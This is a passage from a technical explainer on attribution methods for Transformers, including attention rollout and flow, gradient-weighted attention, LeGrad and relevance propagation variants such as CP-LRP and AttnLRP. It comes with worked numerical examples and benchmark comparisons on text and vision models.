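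$$\tilde A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.05 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tilde A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.4 \\ 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Token 1 therefore gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.67, and Token 2 gets 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.33. The last layer's matrix must be on the left, because the order of matrix multiplication matters. Some implementations skip the halving, which multiplies every score by 2^L but makes no difference once the heatmap is rescaled.

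### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. An input token's score is the maximum flow, the largest amount that the pipes can carry between that token and the chosen token in the last layer. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so flow uses the smallest weight along a path, whereas rollout multiplies the weights.

For Token 1, the path through position 1 has capacities 0.6 and 0.95, so it carries 0.6. The path through position 2 has capacities 0.4 and 0.25, so it carries 0.25. Together they carry 0.85. The same calculation for Token 2 gives 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45.

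| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer's attention weights | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Product of both maps, without residual connections | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Attention rollout | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Attention flow | 0.85 | 0.45 |

The flow scores add up to more than 1 because each one is calculated with the whole network available to a single input token. With more than two layers, paths can share a connection, so adding up the smallest capacity on each path can exceed what that connection can carry. Calculating the flow then requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

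For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a computational complexity on the order of d·n² for rollout and d²·n⁴ for flow. The rollout figure applies to following a single row, such as that of [CLS], down through the layers. Multiplying the full matrices takes on the order of d·n³ operations. For a ViT with 12 layers and 197 tokens, following one row takes about 470,000 multiplications, while the bound for flow is about 217 billion steps. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, note that researchers have hardly evaluated flow on images.

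### Agreement with removing tokens

To test both methods on subject-verb agreement, Abnar and Zuidema replaced one token at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For 2,000 test sentences, they calculated the rank correlation between these leave-one-out scores and the [CLS] row of each map.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
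|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow correlate with token-removal scores much more strongly than raw attention does. The gain is smaller for input gradients, where the correlation rises from 0.46 for raw attention to 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. The correlations also vary a lot between sentences, with last-layer standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.39.

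In the first row, raw attention in layer 1 does almost as well as the full rollout, though nobody could know this without the leave-one-out scores. Rollout in layer 1 lowers the correlation from 0.69 to 0.32, even though it changes the ranking in the [CLS] row only by raising [CLS] itself. Because the measure is so sensitive, some of the differences in the table may come from where one special token ranks.

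The advantage almost disappeared on a second task, in which a DistilBERT model classified the sentiment of film reviews. Over 100 samples, the last-layer correlation with input gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Gradients are an imperfect standard, but the good results on the agreement task don't carry over to every model and task.

Results on individual sentences are also mixed. When the agreement model got a sentence about an "article" on large "systems" right, rollout and flow highlighted both nouns, including the attractor, "systems". For a sentence that the model got wrong, both methods highlighted a plural noun that wasn't the subject, which would explain the error. Abnar and Zuidema also had BERT fill in the pronoun in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love", and only flow matched the model's preference.

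### What rollout assumes

Rollout gives the residual connection half of the total in every layer. However, Kobayashi and colleagues found that other tokens supply only about a fifth of an attention block's output in BERT, and Raghu and colleagues found that the balance shifts with depth in ViT. With weights of 0.8 for the residual connection and 0.2 for attention, the scores in the example change from 0.67 and 0.33 to 0.84 and 0.16. Some models also rescale what attention adds. Rola (2026) points out in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* that DINOv2 does this with learned factors, so a fixed half isn't accurate there either.

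Averaging the heads means that one that puts nearly all its weight on [SEP] because its function doesn't apply counts as much as one that links verbs to their subjects. Rollout also ignores the value vectors, so in the earlier three-token head it would attribute two thirds of the output to Token 1, although nearly all of it came from Token 2. It can't show that a token lowered a score, because products of nonnegative weights are never negative.

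Nothing in R depends on the classifier, so rollout, like raw attention, gives one map for every class.

Causal masking biases rollout toward the first token. In a model that generates text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. After two layers, the rollout for the last token gives the three inputs 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. After 12 layers, it gives the first token 0.94, even though no head attends to that token more than to the others it can see. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without causal masking, and they recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see before using either method on a text generator.

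### Why the rows become alike

Multiplying more layers also makes the rows of R more similar. Each row of a product is a weighted average of the rows of the matrix on the right, and averages differ less than the rows that go into them. The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much difference remains:

$$\kappa(R) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{i,j}\sum_k |R_{ik} - R_{jk}|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In the example, it is 0.7 for layer 1 and 0.4 for layer 2, with the residual connections included. The rows of R are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.39, 0.61), so its coefficient is 0.28, which is 0.7 × 0.4. With more than two tokens, the product of the layers' coefficients is only an upper bound on the coefficient of R, which is usually much lower.

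Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured the effect in Transformers that predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical variables, with one token per variable. They averaged the rollout over the test set. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20, where the heatmaps for all tokens were nearly identical. The models predicted age about equally well at every depth.

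How quickly the rows of R become alike seems to depend mostly on rollout's assumption that the residual connection has a weight of one half. If every attention map had identical rows, only the identity matrices would make the rows of R differ, and the coefficient would be exactly 2^−L. That gives 0.125 for 3 layers and 0.00000095 for 20, and the measured values at all depths are only 1.4 to 1.8 times as large. With a residual weight of 0.8, the same calculation gives 0.012 for 20 layers. The near-identical rows therefore reflect how rollout models the network at least as much as the network itself.

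Identical rows need not be uniform. In the trained models, the common row still gave some variables more weight than others, and it was further from uniform than in untrained models. But identical rows no longer show which token drew on which input, and the remaining ranking of variables is hard to interpret as an explanation of the prediction. On average, between 50% and 78% of its top six variables matched those of a gradient-based attribution method, but over all 72 variables the two rankings were almost unrelated. Biccari and colleagues use rollout only to study how attention propagates and warn against reading it as a faithful attribution.

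They also bound the coefficient of a layer using its attention map alone:

$$\kappa(\tilde A) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + \kappa(A)\big)$$

Rola proved that this bound is exact if and only if, in at least one of the pairs of tokens whose attention rows differ most, each token attends to itself at least as strongly as the other attends to it. Layer 1 of the example meets this condition, and the bound gives the correct 0.7. In layer 2, Token 1 attends to itself with weight 0.2, but Token 2 attends to it with weight 0.4. Adding the identity matrix then cancels part of the difference between the rows, and the bound gives 0.6 instead of the correct 0.4.

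Rola found that, with special tokens left out, the condition held for nearly every input and layer in DINOv2 and two text models, and for 64% of input-layer pairs in ViT-B/16. In two Transformers for tabular data, it held for only 11–44%. Even where the bound is exact in every layer, a small product proves that the rows of the full rollout are nearly identical, but a large one doesn't prove that they differ. Anyone who has computed the full matrix R can avoid this problem by calculating its coefficient directly.

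### Rollout on images

Rollout often does poorly in tests on image models. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) reports that rollout's maps for ViT-B/16 were very stable but nearly flat, highlighting no clear location. Their stability is not much of an advantage, because a flat map has little room to change.

Bousselham and colleagues ran masking tests on four sizes of OpenCLIP and found rollout less faithful than the raw attention map on all of them. They removed the highest-ranked regions first and measured the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better. Rollout scored 23.0 against 20.2 for raw attention on the smallest model, and 48.7 against 31.3 on the largest. The large gap on the largest model is consistent with repeated multiplication making rollout less faithful, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

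Rollout sometimes does better than Grad-CAM. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports a test on a ViT for industrial inspection in which rollout scored 0.221 when the top-ranked regions were deleted, compared with 0.492 for Grad-CAM and 0.480 for a random ranking (lower is better). On MVTec, another inspection dataset, rollout did better than last-layer attention but worse than RISE, which masks random parts of the image and observes the output.

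### Weighting attention by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, made rollout class-specific by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. (Their earlier method multiplies the gradient by propagated relevance instead.) The rule for self-attention keeps the positive products and averages them over the heads:

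$$\bar A^{(l)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^{(l,h)}} \odot A^{(l,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R = \big(I + \bar A^{(L)}\big)\cdots\big(I + \bar A^{(1)}\big)$$

Here H is the number of heads, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign replaces negative numbers with zero. In practice, R starts as I and becomes R + ĀR in each layer, from first to last. The heatmap is the [CLS] row of the final R, without the entry for [CLS] itself.

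The three-token head shows what the gradient adds. If the class score is the head's output, the gradient with respect to each attention weight is that token's value, and multiplying it by the weight gives the token's exact contribution.

| | Attention weight | Gradient | Product | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| Token 2 | 0.245 | 2 | 0.489 | 0.489 |
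| Token 3 | 0.090 | −1 | −0.090 | 0 |

For a class whose score is the negative of the output, all the signs flip and only Token 3 remains. The gradient therefore makes the explanation depend on the value vectors and the class. It also removes the need to assume that all heads matter equally, because a head that hardly affects the score has gradients close to zero.

Unlike in rollout, the rows of I + Ā don't sum to 1, so the scale of the gradients matters. Multiplying out two layers gives

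$$(I + \bar A^{(2)})(I + \bar A^{(1)}) = I + \bar A^{(1)} + \bar A^{(2)} + \bar A^{(2)}\bar A^{(1)}$$

If the gradients are small, the last term is negligible and the heatmap is nearly the sum of the layers' [CLS] rows. If they are large, the product dominates. Doubling all the class scores can therefore change the heatmap without changing the class the model picks.

Researchers have applied the rule to ultrasound scans, DNA sequencing data and detectors of fake audio, among other things. Cui and Fan (2026) argue in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* that the rule is popular because of its benchmark scores and that nobody had properly examined how it works. They mainly object that it approximates a nonlinear model by the model's gradient at one point. Like a saliency map, it may assign zero importance to an input that mattered if the gradient there is zero.

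They also built a toy model with three layers of attention, residual connections and no nonlinear operations. Its output was 0.0955, and in each layer the products of gradient and weight, with residual connections included and negative values kept, added up to exactly that number. One layer's products account for the whole output because the gradient already contains the effect of all later layers. Multiplying the layers together therefore counts the later ones more than once.

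### Keeping negative gradients

Dropping the negative products hides evidence against the class. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) compares the standard rule, which keeps only the positive part, with two alternatives on ViT. Taking absolute values highlighted the objects in a picture, but the maps hardly changed with the class. Keeping the signed gradient worked well on pictures with two objects. With "zebra" as the class, the zebra got positive scores and the elephant next to it got negative ones, whereas the standard rule often gave both some positive scores.

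On pictures with a single object, the signed version failed to cover the object. Cui and colleagues worked around this by adding a picture of another class, such as a zebra, next to the original, and ran masking tests on 5,000 of these extended images. The signed and positive versions performed about equally when the most relevant patches were removed first. When the least relevant patches were removed first, the signed version did clearly better because it removed the zebra early, which helped the model recognize the original object. Every test image contained a competing object, so the tests provide little evidence about ordinary pictures.

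A more useful application is explaining the difference between two class scores. In one photograph of a bald eagle labeled "kite", the signed map showed that the model treated the white head as evidence for "kite". Cui and colleagues checked the training images and found many bald eagles in the "kite" class.

### Other ways to bring in the class

Other methods place the gradient elsewhere or combine the layers differently.

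| Method | What makes the map depend on the class | How it combines layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | The positive gradient of each attention weight | Multiplies them |
| GMAR | One gradient-based weight per head | Multiplies them |
| LeGrad | The positive gradient alone, without the attention weight | Averages them |
| Class-discriminative attention maps (CDAM) | The gradient of each token vector, times the vector | Uses only the last attention step |
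| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation (DAP) | The Grad-CAM score of each patch | Multiplies them |

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) makes the smallest change to rollout. It adds up the absolute or squared gradients in each head and uses the result to weight the heads before rollout. On small images with 200 classes, this improved rollout's deletion score from 12.17 to about 10.6 (lower is better), though Grad-CAM scored 10.09. The insertion score, for adding the most important regions first, rose only from 11.97 to about 12.2. The norm of a gradient has no sign, so a head that lowers the class score can get as much weight as one that raises it. As printed, the algorithm also differs from rollout by multiplying the layers in the opposite order and adding the identity matrix after each multiplication.

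LeGrad drops the attention weights and uses only their gradients. It applies the classifier to the tokens of each layer, takes the gradient of the resulting class score with respect to that layer's attention maps, and sets negative values to zero. It then scores each patch by averaging the patch's column over all heads and rows, and then over layers. Bousselham and colleagues compared the methods on the smallest OpenCLIP model, measuring overlap with the object and, in a masking test, the area under the accuracy curve.

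| Method | Overlap with the object (higher is better) | Masking test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.6 | 23.0 |
| Raw attention | 43.8 | 20.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 44.5 | 22.9 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 47.5 | 17.7 |
| LeGrad | 58.7 | 14.0 |

The LeGrad paper suggests that the method avoids the bright background patches because those patches receive large attention weights for every prompt but have tiny gradients. Averaging is also faster than multiplying. LeGrad processed 96 images per second, compared with 21 for gradient-weighted attention.

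In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) also found that adding results across layers works better than multiplying them. Multiplying many small numbers can leave a map almost entirely zero, which made one rollout-based method do worse than a random ranking on ViT. The gradient-weighted rule didn't have this problem on any of their three image models. To avoid the problem, they treat each layer in turn as the start of the network, compute an attribution for the tokens there, and sum the results over the second half of the layers.

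Both approaches assume that a vector in the middle of the network still represents its patch, an assumption rollout was designed to avoid. The assumption is reasonable for images, because Ghiasi and colleagues found that patch representations in ViT stay local until the last block, but these experiments provide no evidence for it in text models.

CDAM relies on the same assumption in a single layer. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, take the normalized tokens T entering the last attention step and compute

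$$S_{i,c} = \sum_j T_{ij}\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial T_{ij}}$$

This is gradient × input, applied near the end of the network. The scores can be negative, and they explain only the last block and the classifier. On 1,000 pictures with several objects, Brocki and colleagues measured how much a map's masking score dropped when they made the map for the wrong object. A large drop means the map depends on the class. The drop was 739 for CDAM, 681 for Grad-CAM, 293 for gradient-weighted attention and 0 for raw attention. But for the correct object, CDAM and gradient-weighted attention had almost the same masking score (632 and 643). Averaging CDAM over noisy copies of the tokens, as in SmoothGrad, raised its score to 827.

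### Adding Grad-CAM to rollout

Jo, Jang and Park (2026), in *Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability*, use Grad-CAM to steer rollout. They rescale the Grad-CAM scores of the patches to values d_j between 0 and 1, set the value for [CLS] to 1, and multiply each column of the layer's matrix by its d_j:

$$T_{ij} = \frac{\tilde A_{ij}\,d_j}{\sum_k \tilde A_{ik}\,d_k}$$

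The original formula also multiplies each row by d_i, but normalizing the rows cancels this factor. The method then multiplies the matrices T across layers, as in rollout.

The table gives their results for ViT-B on 800 ImageNet pictures. Class sensitivity compares the maps for the predicted class and the strongest competitor, and is 0 if both rank the patches identically. The last column gives the share of the class probability that remains when the model receives only the top 10% of patches.

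| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Class sensitivity | Probability kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.397 | 0.654 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| GMAR | 0.396 | 0.653 | 0.000 | 0.273 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.262 | 0.570 |
| CDAM | 0.484 | 0.745 | 0.303 | 0.549 |
| LeGrad | 0.242 | 0.754 | 0.146 | 0.648 |
| DAP | 0.249 | 0.755 | 0.259 | 0.633 |
| AGCAM | 0.235 | 0.759 | 0.110 | 0.673 |

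GMAR no longer outperforms rollout in a comparison by the same three researchers who proposed it. AGCAM, which also combines gradients and attention, scores best on every measure except class sensitivity. The methods most sensitive to the class are therefore not the most faithful in the masking tests.

CDAM has the worst deletion score in the table, although it did well in Brocki and colleagues' own evaluation. They used a model trained with DINO, whose last-layer attention follows objects closely, and CDAM gives scores close to zero to patches that receive no attention. Models trained on labels have less orderly attention in their last layers. This may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different images and masking procedures.

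DAP improves greatly on rollout, but most of the improvement comes from Grad-CAM. When Jo and colleagues ran ordinary rollout and multiplied only the final map by the Grad-CAM scores, class sensitivity was 0.252, compared with 0.259 for DAP, and the probability kept was 0.629, compared with 0.633. On the smallest ViT, DAP scored worse than plain rollout on both deletion and insertion. Its maps also change with the layer and tensor used to compute the Grad-CAM scores.

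## Propagating relevance through the whole Transformer

Gradient-weighted attention accounts for the layers after an attention map only through a gradient. Relevance propagation starts from the class score and passes it backward layer by layer, through the value vectors, feed-forward layers and residual connections. At each operation it divides the score among the inputs, until every input token has a share. Most research on relevance propagation for Transformers concerns operations where this division is harder than it is for a linear layer.

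### Dividing a score among the inputs

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015 to find how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's prediction. Its central requirement is conservation. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) puts it, the contributions of the neurons in every layer must sum to the score at the output:

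$$\sum_i R_i^{(\text{input})} = \dots = \sum_j R_j^{(l)} = \dots = S_c$$

A linear layer computes z_j = Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j, which is already a sum with one term per input. The basic rule gives each input a share of the output's relevance in proportion to its term:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number ε prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and −2 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, then z = 4 and the inputs receive 12 and −4, which add up to 8. A bias also receives a share, which never reaches the input tokens.

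LRP usually passes all the relevance back unchanged through an activation function such as ReLU, which has one input and one output. This avoids the zero gradients that affect saliency maps. If a network's activation function were the earlier function that flattens out above x = 1, LRP would still pass its full output of 1 back to x.

In a linear network without biases, the basic rule gives each input the same score as gradient × input, which also equals the drop in output when that input alone is set to zero. The methods differ once the network contains anything nonlinear.

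### What makes Transformers difficult

An attention step multiplies the attention weights A by the value vectors V, and both depend on the input. The basic rule can distribute relevance to V with A held fixed, or to A with V held fixed. Each calculation distributes the full relevance, so doing both doubles the total.

Softmax causes a different problem because it gives a positive weight even to a score of zero. In the three-token head, Token 3 has a score of 0 and a weight of 0.090. If a rule passes relevance from the weight back to the score, the next step has to divide it among query-key products that sum to zero, and the shares become extremely large. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) shows this on a question about Mount Everest put to LLaMA 2. Two earlier methods of handling softmax produced relevances with magnitudes up to about 10¹⁵, and the heatmaps looked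 like random noise. With more careful rules, the values stayed between −4 and 4.

Layer normalization does the opposite and makes the total vanish. Doubling every number that enters the layer leaves its output almost unchanged, so gradient × input gives the inputs scores that nearly cancel. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, derive the exact factor:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \frac{\delta}{\delta + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\sum_i R(y_i)$$

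Here δ is the small constant the layer adds to the variance. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, a millionth of the total relevance remains.

Residual sums conserve total relevance but can still produce very large scores. If the residual path carries 1,000 and the layer adds −999, a relevance of 1 at the output splits into 1,000 for the residual path and −999 for the layer. Negative activations make such cancellation more likely, and Transformers commonly use GELU, an activation function that can output negative numbers. Negative activations also rule out an older LRP rule for ReLU networks, which uses only positive activations and positive weights and so ignores the positive contribution of a negative activation times a negative weight.

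Early applications avoided some of these problems by propagating relevance through only part of the model. When Voita and colleagues used LRP to rank the attention heads of a translation model, they stopped at the layer whose heads they wanted to compare instead of continuing to the input words.

### Combining relevance with attention gradients

"Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization", the 2021 conference paper by Chefer and colleagues, describes a method that propagates relevance through the network but uses it to weight attention maps:

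1. Give the class to be explained a relevance of 1 and every other class 0.
2. Propagate relevance backward. At linear layers, count only the inputs whose contribution x_i w_ij isn't negative.
3. At residual sums and matrix products, compute the relevance of both operands and rescale it.
4. In each block, multiply the relevance of every attention weight by the weight's gradient, set negative products to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix.
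5. Multiply the resulting matrices across blocks, as in rollout, and read the [CLS] row.

If the two operands in step 3 are u and v, and R is the relevance arriving from above, the rescaled relevance of u is

$$\bar R^u = R^u\cdot\frac{|\sum R^u|}{|\sum R^u| + |\sum R^v|}\cdot\frac{\sum R}{\sum R^u}$$

The same formula with u and v exchanged gives the relevance of v. For a matrix product, each operand starts with the full total relevance and ends with half of it. For the residual sum above, 1,000 and −999 become 0.50025 and 0.49975. The total is still 1 and neither value is large, but the operand that lowered the sum now has a positive share.

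Step 4 is

$$\bar A^{(b)} = I + \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(b,h)} \odot R^{(b,h)}\right)^{+}$$

where b numbers the blocks and ∇A is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights. The heatmap therefore doesn't conserve relevance, even though the propagation that feeds it does.

Achtibat and colleagues object that multiplying relevance by the gradient gives something close to a squared relevance. In the three-token head, gradient × input would give Token 3's attention weight a relevance of −0.090. Multiplying that relevance by the weight's gradient of −1 gives +0.090, so evidence against the class looks like evidence for it. Chefer and colleagues' propagation rules differ from gradient × input, so the sign won't flip in every case, but this is still a weakness in a method meant to separate classes.

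The tests used ViT-base and ImageNet photographs. The masking test removed 10% to 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A second test compared the heatmaps with outlines of the objects in 4,276 photographs. The last three rows of the table show versions of the method with parts left out.

| Method | Overlap with the object, mIoU (higher is better) | Most relevant pixels removed first (lower is better) | Least relevant pixels removed first (higher is better) |
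|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, last block | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Grad-CAM, their version | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| LRP for ReLU networks, down to the input | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| LRP stopped at the last block | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| Full method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
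| First block only | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

The full method was the best available in 2021 on all three measures. But the last block alone beats rollout on two of them, so multiplying the blocks together adds little. Most of the advantage comes from combining relevance with gradients near the output. LRP did poorly when carried down to the input because it used a rule made for ReLU networks, so its result is weak evidence about later versions of LRP.

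In a text experiment with BERT, the method was also better than the others at finding the passages people had marked as reasons for a film review's verdict. Chefer and colleagues later pointed out that it covers only self-attention, so it can't explain models in which one sequence attends to another. They replaced it with gradient-weighted attention.

### Holding the attention weights constant

Ali and colleagues returned to pure relevance propagation and made it much simpler. Their method, usually called CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), treats the attention weights as constants while it computes the explanation. An attention head then becomes a linear layer that averages its inputs, and the basic rule applies. If A_ji is the weight that token j gives token i, the rule for each vector component is

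$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}\,x_i}{\sum_k A_{jk}\,x_k}\,R(y_j)$$

The method also treats layer normalization's divisor as a constant, leaving only the subtraction of the mean, which is also linear. It assigns no relevance to queries or keys. For the three-token head, the scores equal the contributions from the first section.

These rules don't need separate code, because they give the same result as gradient × input on a model in which the attention weights and the normalization factor don't pass gradients back. In PyTorch, that takes one `detach()` call in each attention head and one in each normalization layer.

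To test the explanations, Ali and colleagues replaced every token with an "unknown" marker, then restored the tokens in order of relevance. They measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability (higher is better). The last column shows results for tweets labelled by emotion.

| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.554 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.675 |
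| Gradient × input | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 |
| Only attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 |
| Only normalization factor constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 |
| Both constant (CP-LRP) | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 |

Nearly all of the improvement over gradient × input comes from how the method handles the normalization layers. Holding only the attention weights constant slightly lowers the score on IMDB. This fits the derivation, in which normalization removes almost all of the total relevance while attention only distorts it. A separate check compared the sum of each explanation's scores with the model's output. On a handwritten-digit classifier, the gradient × input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output, while the CP-LRP sums followed it closely, apart from what the biases absorbed.

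Ali and colleagues also used CP-LRP to look for bias in a DistilBERT model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They explained the difference between the two scores and collected the relevance of every name in the dataset. Relevance was distributed similarly for male and female names. The names that pushed the prediction most towards "positive" were mostly common Western male names such as "lee" and "barry", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it towards "negative". The approach needs no artificial test sentences, but it only produces attributions, so confirming the bias would require an experiment that swaps the names.

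According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, the first implementation of CP-LRP applied LRP rules only in the attention blocks. It still used the ordinary gradient for the activation functions in the feed-forward layers.

### Splitting relevance between weights and values

CP-LRP can't show why a head attended where it did, because nothing reaches the queries and keys. AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, sends half of the relevance of O = AV to the attention weights and half to the value vectors:

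$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp}), \qquad R(V_{ip}) = \sum_j \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R(O_{jp})$$

Here p numbers the components of a value vector, and I have left out the stabilizing ε.

The split is even because the product is zero if either factor is zero, so neither contributes more than the other. The Shapley–Shubik method gives the same split.

The half that goes to the weights then passes through softmax to the scores Z:

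$$R(Z_{ji}) = Z_{ji}\Big(R(A_{ji}) - A_{ji}\sum_k R(A_{jk})\Big)$$

This comes from a linear approximation of softmax at the current scores. The approximation's constant term absorbs part of the relevance, as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues consider this appropriate because softmax produces weights of 1/N even when all N scores are zero. A score of zero now receives no relevance, so the explosion can't occur. Each score's relevance then splits evenly between the query and the key.

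The three-token head shows what the longer route adds, assuming that the queries and keys have no biases.

| | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, through the value | AttnLRP, through the key | AttnLRP, total | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 0.067 | 0.033 | −0.122 | −0.088 | −0.727 |
| Token 2 | 0.489 | 0.245 | 0.094 | 0.339 | 0.497 |
| Token 3 | −0.090 | −0.045 | 0.000 | −0.045 | −0.145 |

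AttnLRP accounts, through the key, for Token 1 drawing attention away from Token 2. It therefore gives Token 1 a negative score, which agrees with the leave-one-out score. CP-LRP can't account for this effect because it holds the attention weights fixed. The drawback of AttnLRP is that its three totals add up to only 0.205, while the output is 0.466. The query receives −0.028, and the constant term in softmax absorbs the other 0.289.

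For Vision Transformers, AttnLRP also replaces the basic rule in linear layers, because that rule gave noisy heatmaps. The replacement, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to contributions with the same sign as the neuron's output. For the neuron with contributions of 6 and −2, the basic rule assigns 150% and −50% of the relevance. With γ = 1, the positive contribution counts double, so the shares become 12/10 and −2/10, or 120% and −20%. The best γ depends on the model and dataset, so it needs tuning for each.

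Achtibat and colleagues measured faithfulness as the area between two masking curves, one from removing the least relevant inputs first and the other from removing the most relevant first. A larger area means a more faithful explanation.

| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2 7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2 7B, next word in Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
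| Gradient-weighted attention | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP, basic rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, the γ-rule accounts for almost all of the gain, and the new attention rules add only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping softmax in standard Vision Transformers when speed matters. On text, the attention rules make a larger difference.

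The gap was widest on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model that uses another softmax to route each token to a few of its feed-forward "experts". In a question-answering test, the highest-scoring token lay inside the correct answer in 96% of cases with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. On Flan-T5-XL, which has no such routing, the figures were 94% and 91%. These figures measure plausibility, since a model may also use words outside the answer. On another plausibility measure, overlap with the answer, AtMan scored higher than AttnLRP on Mixtral (0.83 against 0.72). AtMan is a method that suppresses attention to one token at a time.

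AttnLRP needs about as much computation as one backward pass. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* relies on this efficiency.

That 2026 paper multiplies each input of a forecasting model by a modified gradient, then ranks the inputs by the average absolute value of this product over many samples.

The backward pass also gives a relevance for every neuron it passes through. For the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", the language model Phi-1.5 predicted "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in the feed-forward part of layer 17, responds to sentences about cold. When Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model continued with "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The two neurons together can therefore steer the answer, but because both were changed at once, the experiment doesn't show how much the prediction of "Arctic" depended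 on the first neuron.

### When regrouping a product changes the scores

Splitting relevance evenly at every multiplication has the awkward consequence that the inputs' shares can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the function y = x₁x₂x₃ at the values 2, 3 and 4, where y = 24. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first.

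| | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance for (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance for x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out score | 24 | 24 | 24 |

In the first row, x₃ receives half of 24 and x₁ and x₂ share the other half, while in the second row x₁ receives half. The function is the same in both rows, so a method that depends only on what a model computes would give the same scores for both. Sundararajan and colleagues called this requirement implementation invariance, and integrated gradients satisfy it.

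To see the effect in a trained model, You and colleagues built a small digit classifier with attention but no softmax, so that they could compute the product of queries, keys and values in either order. The two versions gave identical predictions, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. Neither version's scores correlated much with leave-one-out scores (0.07 and −0.07). Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both versions, but these correlated negatively with leave-one-out scores (−0.37), so passing the invariance test evidently doesn't guarantee a good explanation.

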